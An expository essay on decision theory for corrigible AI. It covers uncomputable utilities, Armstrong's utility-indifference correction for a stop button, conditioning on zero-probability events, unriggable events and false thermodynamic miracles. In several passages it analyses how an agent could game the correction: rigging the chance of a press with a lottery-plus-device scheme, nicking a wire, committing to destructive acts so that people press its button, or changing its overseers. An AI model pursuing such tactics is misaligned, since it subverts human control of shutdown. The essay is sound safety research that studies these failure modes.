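| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

These numbers satisfy the equation. For example, after one step without a push, the agent assigns probability 1/6 to a push at step 2, which is worth 10, and 5/6 to a second step without one, which is worth −6. The weighted average is −3.33. Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate every entry, although no program can compute the utility function itself.

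This agent pushes at once, because pushing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth −3.33. It also pushes at once when a push at step n is worth n/(n + 1), because pushing at step 1 is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth about 0.24. But the choice depends on what the agent believes it will do later. If it were certain that it would push at step 2, waiting would be worth 2/3, and it would wait. If an agent always believes there is at least a 1% chance that it will never push if it waits, it values waiting at less than 0.99, so it pushes by step 99 at the latest. An agent whose doubts fade fast enough can wait forever, wrongly expecting at each step to push at the next.

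Demski accepts this and says that the example does not solve the procrastination paradox. He offers it only to show that an agent can evaluate such a goal coherently. He would prefer to base the theory on logical induction, a method of giving probabilities to unproved statements so that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit them. He concedes that where delay brings a real benefit, an agent using this method could procrastinate forever. The agent could hold a coherent but false belief that it will stop, because the method doesn't guarantee true beliefs about questions that no program can settle.

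### Kosoy's objection

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, doubts that such convenient beliefs are common. In a review of Demski's post, she describes a case in which somebody picks a computer program at random before the first day, and a machine pushes the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. An agent can easily compute the probability of a push within the first thousand days, because it only has to consider the programs' first thousand steps. The probability that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program halts, which is known as Chaitin's constant and is uncomputable. The agent can raise its estimate towards the true value by running more programs for longer, but it has no general way to tell how far off it still is.

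A computable utility never causes this problem. If an agent's beliefs about every finite stretch of days are computable, the agent can use the cut-off that Yang and colleagues use for learning and average the utility over finitely many beginnings of histories. With an uncomputable utility, the same beliefs may or may not give a computable average, and Demski's and Kosoy's examples are one case of each.

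The agent observes single days and has to infer from them a probability for "never pushed". Describing the world as only two possibilities, "pushed at some time" and "never pushed", makes the utility trivial to compute but does not help with this inference.

In the discussion of the post, Demski suggests dropping countable additivity, a rule of probability theory. Under that rule, the probability that a push ever happens must equal the infinite sum of the probabilities of a first push on each day. Because an agent can check only finitely many such constraints, Demski would require only that its probabilities add up over finitely many events. In Kosoy's case, the agent could then guess the probability that a push ever happens and revise the guess later. The guess would be coherent, but the agent's beliefs about particular days would not ensure that it was accurate.

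Demski and Kosoy also disagree about whether a theory of rational agents needs to cover such goals. Demski wants it to cover every coherent preference so that it doesn't exclude any that people actually have. Where no policy is best, he would try to limit the agent's loss, though he says he has not yet tested this idea. Kosoy finds discontinuous utilities strange and poorly motivated, and thinks researchers should understand computable ones thoroughly before they generalise. Her example shows that the values of events are not always easy to compute, but it doesn't settle whether somebody could reasonably want the button pushed at some time.

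### Making the utility continuous

A designer who agrees with Kosoy can replace the goal with a continuous one. The table shows the effects of three such replacements when a push at step n was originally worth n/(n + 1).

| Replacement | Best policy | What happens to the original values |
|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon of 100 steps | Push at step 100 | Every push after step 100 drops to 0 |
| Discount of 1% per step | Push at step 9 or 10 | Every push loses value, and late ones lose nearly all of it |
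| Continuous, with the value of every push unchanged | Never push | Never pushing rises from 0 to 1 |

The finite horizon does not affect pushes up to the deadline. But suppose the button jams until step 101. A push at that step was worth more than 0.99 under the original goal but is worth nothing under the new one, so the agent has no reason to make it.

Discounting multiplies the value of a push at step n by 0.99^n, which reverses most of the original ranking. The designer preferred a push at step 1,000 to one at step 10, but the discounted agent values the later push at less than 0.0001. A discount factor closer to 1 changes the original values less but makes the agent wait longer. With a factor of 0.9999 the agent pushes at step 99 or 100, and with 0.999999 at step 999 or 1,000. As the factor approaches 1, the best step for the push grows without bound, and the policies approach the one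 that never pushes. Yang and colleagues describe several methods for temporal-logic goals that also match the original goal only in a limit that can't be reached.

Other continuous utilities face the same constraint: as n grows, the value of a push at step n has to approach the value of never pushing. If the designer keeps the original values for pushes, these approach 1, so never pushing must also be worth 1 and the agent has no reason to push. To avoid this, the designer has to make late pushes nearly worthless, or set the value of never pushing between 0 and 1 and have the values of late pushes approach it.

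A finite horizon can fully express a goal with a real deadline, such as the factory's, as long as it includes the deadline. A continuous utility can't fully express a permanent prohibition, because it can't penalize violations equally on every possible day. The penalty has to shrink toward zero for later and later days. If a person wants humanity to survive indefinitely, a continuous utility would have to treat extinction in the sufficiently distant future as almost as good as survival. Some people may accept that, although it differs from their original goal.

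Attaching utility to events leaves all the original values unchanged. But the agent may then have no best policy, and its actions depend on what it believes it will do later.

### Beliefs that stop before the history does

So far the agent has had some belief about every future day, but Wyeth and Hutter study agents whose beliefs can stop at some point. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a program could describe, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and maximises its expected reward. Some of these programs print predictions for a while and then stop printing, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities the agent gives to the possible next observations may therefore add up to less than 1. For example, if there are two possible observations and the agent gives each a probability of 0.3, the remaining 0.4 is missing.

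Under the "death" reading, the missing 0.4 is the chance that the history ends there, so the designer has to give utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones. Under the "ignorance" reading, the history goes on and the agent has no idea how to divide the 0.4 among the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter consider every way of dividing it and take the lowest expected utility. In effect, all of the missing probability goes to the worst continuation, which may include bad choices by the agent itself.

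The two readings can lead to different utilities in the button example. Suppose the goal is never to push the button, worth 1 if the agent never does and 0 otherwise, and the agent's predictions stop before any push. Under the death reading, a designer would naturally give 1 to a history that ended without a push. Under the ignorance reading, that history gets 0, because in the worst continuation the agent pushes the button the next day. If the goal is to push the button at some time, such a history gets 0 under the ignorance reading, and most designers would also give it 0 under the death reading.

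Wyeth and Hutter prove that both readings give AIXI's usual value when the utility is a discounted sum of rewards, no reward is negative, and zero is a possible reward. Under these conditions, the worst continuation adds no further reward, and neither does death. If zero is not a possible reward, the readings can lead to opposite choices. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that the history stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^−t. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Under the death reading, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. Under the ignorance reading, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and the agent chooses action 2.

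The ignorance reading has a computational advantage. If programs can approximate both the utility and the agent's beliefs from below, with estimates that never fall, then a program can approximate the expected utility in the same way. This works because the ignorance reading initially assigns missing probability to the worst continuation, so accounting for more of it cannot lower the estimate. Under the death reading the result can fail, for example when rewards are negative. An agent that learns that a history probably continues must then lower its estimate, because more steps mean more losses.

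The theorem behind this advantage contains a slip that affects the button example. Wyeth and Hutter write that a utility must be continuous if a program can approximate it from below. Their own example, with its reward of 1 − 1/t, is a counterexample. A program can approximate this utility from below by starting at 0 and raising its estimate when it sees a push, yet the utility is discontinuous and has no best policy. The approximation result still holds if the "maximum" over policies is replaced by a least upper bound. For the button, this bound is 1, and a program can approach it from below even though no policy attains it.

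Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They also say that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Either way, the designer has to decide what an unfinished history is worth. The designer has more freedom under the death reading, because a finite history can be worth more than its worst continuation, whereas under the ignorance reading it is always worth exactly as much as that continuation.

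## Why expected utility given an impossible event has no value

An unfinished history needs a value because the agent thinks it may happen. Once the agent is certain of a press, Armstrong's correction also requires a value for days that the agent has ruled out.

### Armstrong's original formula

Armstrong starts with an AI and a guard who keeps a finger on a detonator. An AI that plans to misbehave has a reason to seize the detonator first, so Armstrong wants the AI to be indifferent to whether the explosives go off. The designer could give destruction the same utility as successful misbehaviour, but would then have to know what the AI counts as success and how much it values that success. Armstrong's correction requires only access to the AI's utility function u and the ability to change it.

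Let X be an event with two possible results, such as a measurement that sets off the explosives if X = 1 and leaves them alone if X = 0. Put two histories in the same group if they are identical up to the moment of X. Each group E then has a part E₁, where X = 1, and a part E₀, where X = 0. For any set of histories S, let U(S) be its conditional expected utility:

U(S) = (sum of P(h)u(h) over the histories h in S) / P(S).

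The corrected utility w equals u in every history where X = 0 and in every history where X never takes place. Where X = 1, it is

w(h) = u(h) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The version that Soares and colleagues applied to a stop button differs only in using a separate utility after a press.

Suppose the AI expects a utility of 80 if the explosives don't go off. If they do go off, two histories are equally likely, one worth 10 and the other 0, so their average is 5. The correction adds 75 to each, which makes them worth 85 and 75. Their average is now 80, but they still differ by 10, so the AI ranks them as before.

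The proof takes two lines. Within E₁, the correction adds the same amount to every history, so it moves the average by that amount:

average of w over E₁ = U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀).

Within E₀, w is the same as u, so its average is also U(E₀). If X = 1 has probability p, the group is worth p·U(E₀) + (1 − p)·U(E₀) = U(E₀). This doesn't depend on p, so the AI gains nothing by changing p. It may still have a reason to prevent the measurement, because the correction doesn't change the utility of histories without one.

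Armstrong also proves that the averages of w match over any collection of groups, so a designer with only a rough copy of the utility function can check that the correction is working. The check requires X to have the same probability in every group. Suppose two groups are equally likely, with U(E₀) equal to 10 in one and 2 in the other. If X = 1 has probability 0.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, the corrected average is 9.2 over histories with X = 1 and 2.8 over those with X = 0, even though the averages match within each group.

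### Zero divided by zero

The proof needs both halves of the group to have positive probability. Armstrong points out that if the AI works out in advance that X = 0 has probability zero, it has to correct the utility of possible histories with the average utility of impossible ones, which is zero divided by zero. He says this may cause errors, depending on the implementation, and prefers a quantum measurement for X so that the AI cannot predict the result.

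His theorem that the AI stays indifferent as it gathers information does not exclude this case. The theorem holds because histories in the same group have the same record up to X, so anything the AI learns before X rules out all of them or none. But the record may already settle that X = 1, for example because the AI has read the device's settings. The group then contains no histories with X = 0, so U(E₀) has nothing to average.

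A very small probability does no harm. In the example, U(E₀) is 80 whether E₀ has a probability of one in ten or one in a billion, because the numerator shrinks along with the denominator. In general, U(E₀) is the number that satisfies

P(E₀) × U(E₀) = the sum of P(h)u(h) over E₀.

If P(E₀) is zero, the equation becomes 0 × U(E₀) = 0, which is true whether U(E₀) is 80, −3 or a million. *Logic, Reasoning under Uncertainty and Causality* (2010) makes the same point about probabilities, that an ordinary probability measure contains too little information to determine probabilities conditional on an event with probability zero.

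### Null propositions in Jeffrey's theory

Jeffrey's decision theory treats every desirability as a conditional expected utility, so it leaves the desirability of every null proposition undefined. It weights desirabilities by probability, so if B is null and A is not, the desirability V(A or B) equals V(A), whatever value V(B) is given. V(B) therefore can't be inferred from the agent's attitudes to other propositions. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, use this fact to identify null events from preferences alone. Roughly, an event is null if adding any part of it to another event, or taking any part away, never changes how that other event ranks. Their axioms require a complete ranking only of the non-null events.

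A contradiction cannot have a place in the agent's preference ranking. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, lists an averaging axiom: if A and B cannot both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. Let F be a contradiction, so that "A or F" is equivalent to A. If the agent preferred A to F, A would have to rank strictly below itself, and if the agent preferred F to A, A would have to rank strictly above itself. Both are impossible, so A and F would have to be equally good. The same holds for every other proposition, so the agent would be indifferent between all of them. Broome avoids this by excluding F from the ranking.

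*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay, defends such exclusions under the name "austerity", the principle that a theory should not force an agent to rank things it is certain cannot happen. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory violates this principle because it requires preferences over every way of assigning consequences to states of the world, including an act that results in nuclear war if it rains.

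Austerity reasonably limits what an agent must have opinions about, but it also limits talk of what would have happened. In the discussion below the essay, a defender of the view replies that much of this talk is about the future. Someone who picks the room with less money and says "I should have entered room B" is learning which room to pick next time. The defender grants that some counterfactuals can't be translated this way. Armstrong's correction is one of them, because it requires a figure for today's output without a press, even if the factory closes tonight and the agent never faces a similar choice.

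### Filling the gap by convention

A programmer can suppress the error by writing "if the probability is zero, return zero", but this rule changes what the agent does. In the factory example, a day without a press is worth 100 after a prompt start, so under the correction a press is also worth 100. The agent can send the manager a message that makes a press more likely. If the message leaves a 0.001 chance of no press, the average output without a press is still 100, and the agent is indifferent to sending it. If the message makes the press certain, the rule replaces 100 with 0, so the agent refuses to send it and would give up almost the whole day's output to keep that 0.001 chance. If the programmer returns 1,000 instead of zero, the agent sends the message to make the press certain.

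No single constant can remove these motives, because the intended number depends on what the agent has done. It is 100 after a prompt start and 98 after the delay for the lock. If a press is certain either way, an agent that always uses 100 values the two equally and has no reason to start promptly.

A utility of 0 has no fixed meaning. The designer can measure output as goods made, so that an idle day scores 0, or as goods made minus 100, so that a full day's output of 100 goods scores 0. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser makes the same choices on both scales. But under the convention that expected utility given an impossible event is 0, a ruled-out day counts as idle on the first scale and as fully productive on the second.

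Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, mention a similar convention for probabilities, a function that sets every conditional probability to 1 when the condition has probability zero. The function satisfies their axioms, and they use it to show that ordinary conditional probability is a special case of their system. It can't be used for averaging, because each ruled-out history would get a weight of 1. Three histories worth 100, 90 and 0 would then have an "average" of 190.

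### A broken wire or a fire

Suppose the manager has connected a timer to a mechanical arm that will press the stop button at noon. The button can stay unpressed only if the wire to the arm breaks, in which case the production line runs all day, or if the building burns down in the morning. If we count output in batches of ten, u is 10 when the wire breaks and 0 when the building burns.

First let the agent have a slight doubt about the timer. It gives the broken wire a small probability e and the fire the much smaller probability e². Its expected output given no press is

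(10 × e + 0 × e²) / (e + e²) = 10/(1 + e),

which tends to 10 as e shrinks. If the two probabilities change places, the result is 10e/(1 + e), which tends to 0. If they are equal, it is 5 throughout.

| e | Wire e, fire e² | Wire e², fire e | Wire e, fire e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 9.90 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Limit | 10 | 0 | 5 |

In all three columns, the agent's beliefs approach the same limit, in which a press has probability 1 and the two accidents have probability 0. An agent that starts from those limiting beliefs cannot tell which column it belongs to. Other ratios between the accident probabilities can give any number between 0 and 10. For example, probabilities of 3e for the wire and e for the fire give 7.5.

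The designer meant the correction to credit the agent with the output of an ordinary day on which nobody wanted it to stop, not a day on which either accident happened. A broken wire gives the right figure only by luck. When the agent conditions on "no press", it looks for the least unlikely explanation of a missing press. An intervention that sets the button to "unpressed" would instead leave the wire and the building intact.

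### When nearby events supply an answer

Some conditions with probability zero cause little trouble. As Hájek says, the usual ratio definition of conditional probability gives no value for them, yet the conditional probability may still be well defined. *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* points out that scientists routinely condition on such events. A navigator may estimate her position from her distance to a landmark, although any exact distance had probability zero beforehand. She can consider the distances within a metre of the reading, then within a centimetre, and see what value her estimate approaches.

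The answer can still depend on what counts as near. Suppose two sensors each show a number between 0 and 1, all pairs of readings are equally likely, and we want the average reading when the sensors agree exactly. If near-agreement means a small difference between the readings, the average tends to 1/2. If it means a ratio close to 1, the average tends to 2/3, because high readings can then differ by more and still count as close. The navigator can use her instrument to determine which kind of closeness matters. For a button that is certain to be pressed, the three columns of the table are three ways of approaching the same condition, and there is no instrument to determine which one to use.

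### Taking conditional probability as basic

Mathematicians have built systems of probability that accept null conditions directly. Halpern, in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, compares the main ones. The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed in the 1930s to start from conditional probabilities instead of calculating them from unconditional ones. In the system that Halpern calls a conditional probability space, a function P(V | U) has to obey three rules:

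- P(U | U) = 1.
- Given U, the probabilities of two events that cannot both happen add up.
- If V is part of X and X is part of U, then P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U).

In the factory, let V be the broken wire, X the absence of a press, and U everything that could happen. The agent is certain of a press, so P(V | U) and P(X | U) are both zero. The third rule becomes 0 = P(V | X) × 0, which holds for any value of P(V | X). So an agent can obey every rule whether it is sure that a missing press would mean a broken wire or sure that it would mean a fire.

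The rules limit how the answers fit together. One of Halpern's examples, applied to the factory, has four possible causes for a missing press: a broken wire, a fire, a flood and a strike. Suppose the agent, comparing them in pairs, judges a flood twice as likely as a broken wire, a fire twice as likely as a strike, the wire and the fire equally likely, and the flood and the strike equally likely. The fire is then twice as likely as the flood, and so four times as likely as the wire, even though the agent judged the fire and the wire equally likely. If the agent only conditions on pairs, these judgments break none of the three rules. Once it must also condition on all four causes together, as in the stricter systems named after Popper, no assignment of probabilities fits these judgments.

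The stricter rules would thus expose inconsistency, but the designer still has to supply the odds. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, raise the related worry that Popper functions may give infinite sets probabilities that seem unconnected to those of their members. They try to ease the worry by tying these functions to infinitesimal probabilities.

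### Ranked lists of probability measures

An agent can also hold several probability measures in order of importance, an approach that Halpern takes from the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel. One can read the list as a series of hypotheses about how the world works. The agent uses the first until it observes something that has probability zero under that hypothesis, then moves to the next one under which the observation has positive probability.

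In the factory example, the first measure gives the press probability 1, so the agent uses the second measure to condition on "no press". If the second measure gives the broken wire probability 1 and the third gives the fire probability 1, the expected output is 10. If those two measures are swapped, it is 0. If the second measure gives each accident probability 1/2, it is 5.

When such an agent makes ordinary choices, the later measures only break ties. In one of Halpern's examples, the first measure makes two states equally likely and the second makes one of them certain. The agent prefers a bet that pays 1 in that state to a bet that pays 1 in the other. But if the prize in the other state is even slightly larger than 1, the agent prefers the bet on the other state.

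Armstrong's correction gives the later measures far more influence. They determine U(E₀), and the formula adds this number in full to the utility of histories the agent is certain will happen. Moving the fire from third place to second lowers the value of a press that is certain to happen by 10.

The agent may then try to reorder its own list. Suppose the fire is in second place, so a press is worth 0. If the agent nicks the wire, a break becomes more likely than the fire and moves ahead of it. A press is now worth 10, although it is still certain under the first measure. The agent would nick the wire even if doing so halved the day's output, because a press would still be worth 5. It gains no real output from this. The repaired goal gives it a motive to tamper with the wire that the original goal did not.

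### Infinitesimal probabilities

An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number. If the wire has an infinitesimal probability e and the fire has probability e², the earlier calculation still works. The expected output given no press is 10/(1 + e), which differs from 10 by an infinitesimal, so the agent can round it to 10. If the two probabilities are swapped, the agent rounds the result to 0.

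These systems are closely related. For a finite set of histories, Halpern proves that Popper's functions correspond one to one with ranked lists whose measures don't overlap. He also proves that ranked lists and infinitesimal probabilities can express the same comparisons of expected utility. The matches can fail for infinite sets, but Brickhill and Horsten prove that every infinitesimal probability function of the kind they study is infinitely close to one of Popper's, and vice versa. They conclude that anyone who trusts one of the systems has a reason to trust the others. These results make the systems more credible as accounts of probability, but translating a belief between systems only preserves whatever order the agent had already given to the wire and the fire.

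Brickhill and Horsten's construction depends on such choices. It finds a probability in an infinite set from the event's share of larger and larger finite samples. Consider a fair lottery with tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Among the first n tickets, exactly half have even numbers if n is even, and slightly fewer than half if n is odd. To get a probability, somebody first has to pick an "ultrafilter", a rule that decides, for every set of samples, whether that set or its complement counts. If the even values of n count, an even ticket wins with probability exactly 1/2, and if the odd values count, the probability is infinitesimally less. The construction also allows somebody to weight the outcomes. The lottery's designer would give them equal weights, but the factory's designer would have to invent the weights.

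The philosopher Alexander Pruss argues that infinitesimal probabilities are underdetermined, meaning there is no rational reason to pick one infinitesimal value over another. *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020) replies that his alternative values come from "external" measures, which lie outside the part of the extended number system to which the theorems of ordinary mathematics carry over. It proposes allowing only measures from inside that part. A companion paper, *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020), calls Pruss's claim baseless on similar grounds.

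This reply may work for an infinite lottery, but it doesn't help the factory's designer, who has only three outcomes to consider: the press, the broken wire and the fire. Any three non-negative numbers from the extended system that add up to 1 form an internal measure on them. Giving e to the wire and e² to the fire is as acceptable as the reverse.

### Conditions that logic rules out

An agent can create null conditions by being predictable. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. Under a sufficiently accurate description, every action that the agent won't take has probability zero, so the agent cannot compute its expected utility given that action. Adding artificial uncertainty about the agent's choice makes these expected utilities computable but may bring back the problem of the wire and the fire. Suppose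 the agent will take the best action only if cosmic rays damage its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and ought to pay for a reset. The action then looks worse than it is, because its expected utility includes the effects of the damage that would have led the agent to take it.

Since the program fixes the action, supposing a different one contradicts a provable fact. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* shows how this misleads a procedure that chooses actions by searching for proofs. The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches action by action for a proof that the action implies the outcome, and recommends the first action for which it finds one.

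Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the procedure must find the best action for a program that always chooses Low. The procedure can prove that the program does not choose Medium. In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the procedure can also prove that if the program chooses Medium, the outcome is 3. If it tries Medium before High, it recommends Medium, which would really yield 2. It could equally prove that choosing Medium yields 1 or has any other consequence, such as making the moon fall down.

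The procedure avoids this error when it analyses itself. If it could prove that it will not take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. It would then have to return that action or another with a proof of the best outcome. If the proof system is consistent, it cannot return the first, because that would contradict the proof that it won't, and returning another does bring about the best outcome. So if the procedure does not get the best outcome, there is no proof that it will not take some action, and every implication it finds is genuine. This defence does not cover the analysis of other programs. It also gives no expected utilities in a world with chance events, where the agent would again have to condition on an action of probability zero.

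Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that many agents never need to reason from an impossible supposition. He examines functional decision theory, in which an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure recommended each action. This can mean "if this particular mathematical function gave a different output", which is impossible, or "if whatever procedure I use recommended something else", which is possible because the agent could have used a different procedure. People rarely know exactly how they decide, so the possible reading usually suits them. But an AI with access to its own source code may be certain which function it uses, and certain that it would still be using it under the supposition, in which case it needs counterpossibles (conditionals with impossible antecedents).

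Philosophers have several theories of what it means to suppose something impossible. Some add impossible worlds and rank them by their similarity to the actual one, and others add mathematical facts to causal models as if those facts could vary. Wolfgang Schwarz worries that such suppositions break the laws of probability. If an agent supposes that a button is both pressed and not pressed, each claim seems to get probability 1, although the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek answers that the agent may be using "not" in an unusual sense. The laws still hold for "not" in the theorist's ordinary sense, so the agent's probabilities can remain coherent.

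Kocurek suggests that we reason from an impossibility by exploring other interpretations of the words that state it. In the factory, "pressed and not pressed" might describe a button that somebody touched without triggering it, so the line runs all day. It might also describe a button that triggered a shutdown without anybody touching it, so output stops at noon. He says that agents consider only a small set of reasonable interpretations, but he does not offer a complete theory of which ones.

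## Requiring that the event stay possible

A designer can keep undefined averages out of a goal by ensuring that the event it refers to always has some chance of happening. For Armstrong's correction, this means that "no press" must be strongly attainable. The average output on days without a press then always has a value, but that value can still badly mislead the agent.

### A lottery ticket and a device

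Write E[u | no press; a] for the average of u on days without a press when the agent's first action is a. In this notation, the correction that Soares and colleagues study replaces v after a press with v − E[v | press; a] + E[u | no press; a]. If the chance of a press is p, the first action is worth

(1 − p) × E[u | no press; a] + p × (E[v | press; a] − E[v | press; a] + E[u | no press; a]) = E[u | no press; a].

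The two averages of v cancel, and p drops out. The correction adds the same amount to the utility of each possible second action, so it does not change which one is best, and the agent can work out its second action from v alone. The definition is therefore not circular, even though the average of v depends on what the agent does after a press, which depends on the corrected utility.

When choosing its first action, the agent therefore behaves exactly like one that pursues u and is sure that nobody will press the button. But the agent can influence whether anyone presses the button on a given day, so this behavior may not be what the designer wanted.

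Suppose a day of ordinary work is worth 10. The agent could instead spend the day's budget on a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a prize worth 1,000. It could also build a device that presses the stop button unless the ticket wins.

| Plan | Chance of no press | Average of u given no press |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.9 | 10 |
| Ticket alone | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| Ticket and device | 0.000001 | 1,000 |

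With the device in place, a day passes without a press only if the ticket has won, so the agent prefers the ticket and the device to ordinary work. On 999,999 days out of a million, it does no work, loses the lottery and shuts down. A ticket with one chance in a trillion would score just as well, since only the size of the prize matters. *Forum Digest* (2015), a list of posts on AI control, includes one on such devices, under the name "infinite improbability drives", by Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*.

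A rule that ignores very unlikely gains would not help. After the correction, the plan is worth 1,000 on average whether the ticket wins or loses, so the agent sees no unlikely gain to ignore.

Soares and colleagues describe more troubling versions. An agent that cannot reach its own button may commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that people press the button for it. If people would shut the agent down after what it considers good luck, it has a reason to change those people.

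Replacing the correction with fixed weights doesn't remove the problem. The Arbital entry on utility indifference considers an agent that maximises

0.75 × E[u | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[v | press; a],

whatever the real chance of a press. If a safe shutdown is worth 10, ordinary work scores 10 and the ticket with the device scores 752.5. The agent acts as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

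The designer could try to make the weights match the real chance of a press, but there may be no stable match. In the entry's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. Suppose u and v count the impact as equally bad, and the agent starts with a weight of 10% on a press. It plans to press the button only if the asteroid hits, which seems to cut the chance of an impact to 10%. But under that plan, the real chance of a press is 99%. With a weight of 99%, the best plan is to press only if the asteroid misses, which makes the real chance of a press 1%. With a weight of 1%, the agent returns to its first plan, and the cycle repeats.

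### Events that the agent cannot rig

The agent can exploit these goals because it controls the probability of the event they depend on. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a class of events that prevents this. They give each event X an indicator I_X, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every complete history. The number is 1 if X definitely happened, 0 if it definitely did not, and in between if the history doesn't settle whether it happened. For example, if X is a fair coin landing heads and nobody ever looks at the coin, the number is 1/2 in every history.

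After a partial history h, the probability of X under policy π is the average of the indicator:

I_X^π(h) = sum of P(h′ | h, π) × I_X(h′) over the complete histories h′.

The event X is unriggable if, for every partial history h and any two policies π and π′,

I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h).

"No press" fails this test, because its probability is 0.9 under ordinary work and one in a million with the device. A coin toss that the agent cannot affect passes. An event with probability zero also passes, so a designer who wants to condition on an unriggable event must check that it is possible.

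The probabilities have to come from the agent's own model of the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that this model is correct, but they warn that the designer must use it even when it is wrong. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it can influence a coin toss by blowing on the coin has a reason to blow on it.

The definition fixes the probability of an event but does not stop the agent from making other outcomes depend on it. For example, an agent that cannot change the probability of a fair coin landing heads can still bet on heads.

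### Making the switch depend on chance

Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, suggests tying the goal to a random event that the agent cannot manipulate. It might be a chaotic physical process, or the result of a past process that somebody recorded but has not yet revealed. The agent changes its goal only if the manager presses the button and the random event has a specified outcome. The designer makes that outcome almost certain but leaves the other one possible.

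In the factory, suppose the signal from the button travels through a link that fails with probability 10^−100. If the manager presses and the link works, the agent receives

v − E[v | press, link works; a] + E[u | press, link fails; a].

It receives u in all other histories. The averages of v cancel again, so a press is worth E[u | press, link fails; a] on average. The comparison is now with days when somebody pressed but the signal got lost, instead of days when nobody pressed.

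The lottery device no longer benefits the agent. If the link's failure is independent of everything else, conditioning on it does not change the odds of the lottery. The ticket still has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and the plan is worth 0.001, so the agent goes to work. This holds only if the agent cannot affect the link. If it could, it would press the button for certain and break the link only if the ticket won, and the plan would again score 1,000.

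The formula still has a gap when the agent makes a press impossible, because the average given "press, link fails" then has no value. This gap is as harmless as the one in the locked-door case, but a designer who wants to close it can use a hidden bit that is almost always 0 and has a 10^−100 chance of being 1. A press counts as 1 and no press as 0, and the agent pursues u when the button matches the bit and the corrected v when it does not. A match is possible under every policy, so the average of u given a match always has a value.

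This change brings the lottery device back. With the device running, a match occurs if the ticket wins while the bit is 0, which has a probability of about one in a million, or if it loses while the bit is 1, which has a probability of about 10^−100. Given a match, the ticket has almost certainly won, so the plan scores almost exactly 1,000. A match is always possible, but the agent controls how likely it is. The agent cannot rig the failure of the link, and that protects its goal better than an average that always has a value.

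In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Soares raises a different worry, about Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a smaller prize in an open one. Suppose X is almost certainly 1, and the prediction is tied to the player's choice only if X = 1. A player that plans for X = 0 takes both boxes, and almost always finds the closed one empty. Armstrong replies that he intended the method for events such as a button press, which could have turned out differently while the agent's choice stayed the same, and not for suppositions about the agent's own decision.

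### False thermodynamic miracles

Armstrong also used random events to make an agent act on a belief that it does not hold. *Forum Digest* lists his posts on "false thermodynamic miracles", in which he looks for ways to make an agent act as if it were almost certain of something almost impossible.

In one thought experiment, a wire carries a signal through a noisy gas. The signal nearly always arrives intact, but with some tiny probability m, the gas molecules happen to move in a way that erases it and writes a random one in its place. This is the "miracle". A second AI at the far end of the wire switches on only if it receives a particular code of 100 binary digits. The operators send that code.

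The first AI's utility function assigns the same value to every history without a miracle, so its actions affect its utility only if a miracle occurs.

| What happens to the signal | Probability | Can the first AI affect its utility? |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives untouched | 1 − m | No |
| The gas replaces it with a different code | m × (1 − 2^−100) | Yes |
| The gas replaces it with the same code | m × 2^−100 | Yes |

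Since 2^−100 is about 8 × 10^−31, the second row far outweighs the third. The first AI therefore plans as if the second one will almost certainly stay off, even though it correctly predicts that the code will almost certainly get through.

When the code arrives, the second row is ruled out. The first AI can now affect its utility only if the gas erased the code and then, by chance, wrote the same one again. The second AI is running in that history, so the first AI starts to plan for a world where the second AI is running. The first AI expected to change its plans this way, but that gave it no reason to prepare, because its utility is constant in nearly all the histories where it makes this change.

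Armstrong calls the miracles false because the operators observe no miracle and the first AI does not believe that one has occurred. The method needs a definition of "miracle" that the AI cannot satisfy by tampering with the wire.

A purely computational version replaces the gas with a powerful predictor. The predictor works out the probability the agent gives to each of the 2^100 possible codes and sends the least likely one, or the first in numerical order if several tie. If the agent gives a code a higher probability, the predictor becomes less likely to send it, so a consistent agent has to treat all the codes as equally likely. The operators then know that the code will be all zeros, while the agent gives that code a probability of 2^−100. This version is more fragile than the wire, because a slight unevenness in the agent's probabilities would change which code the predictor sends.

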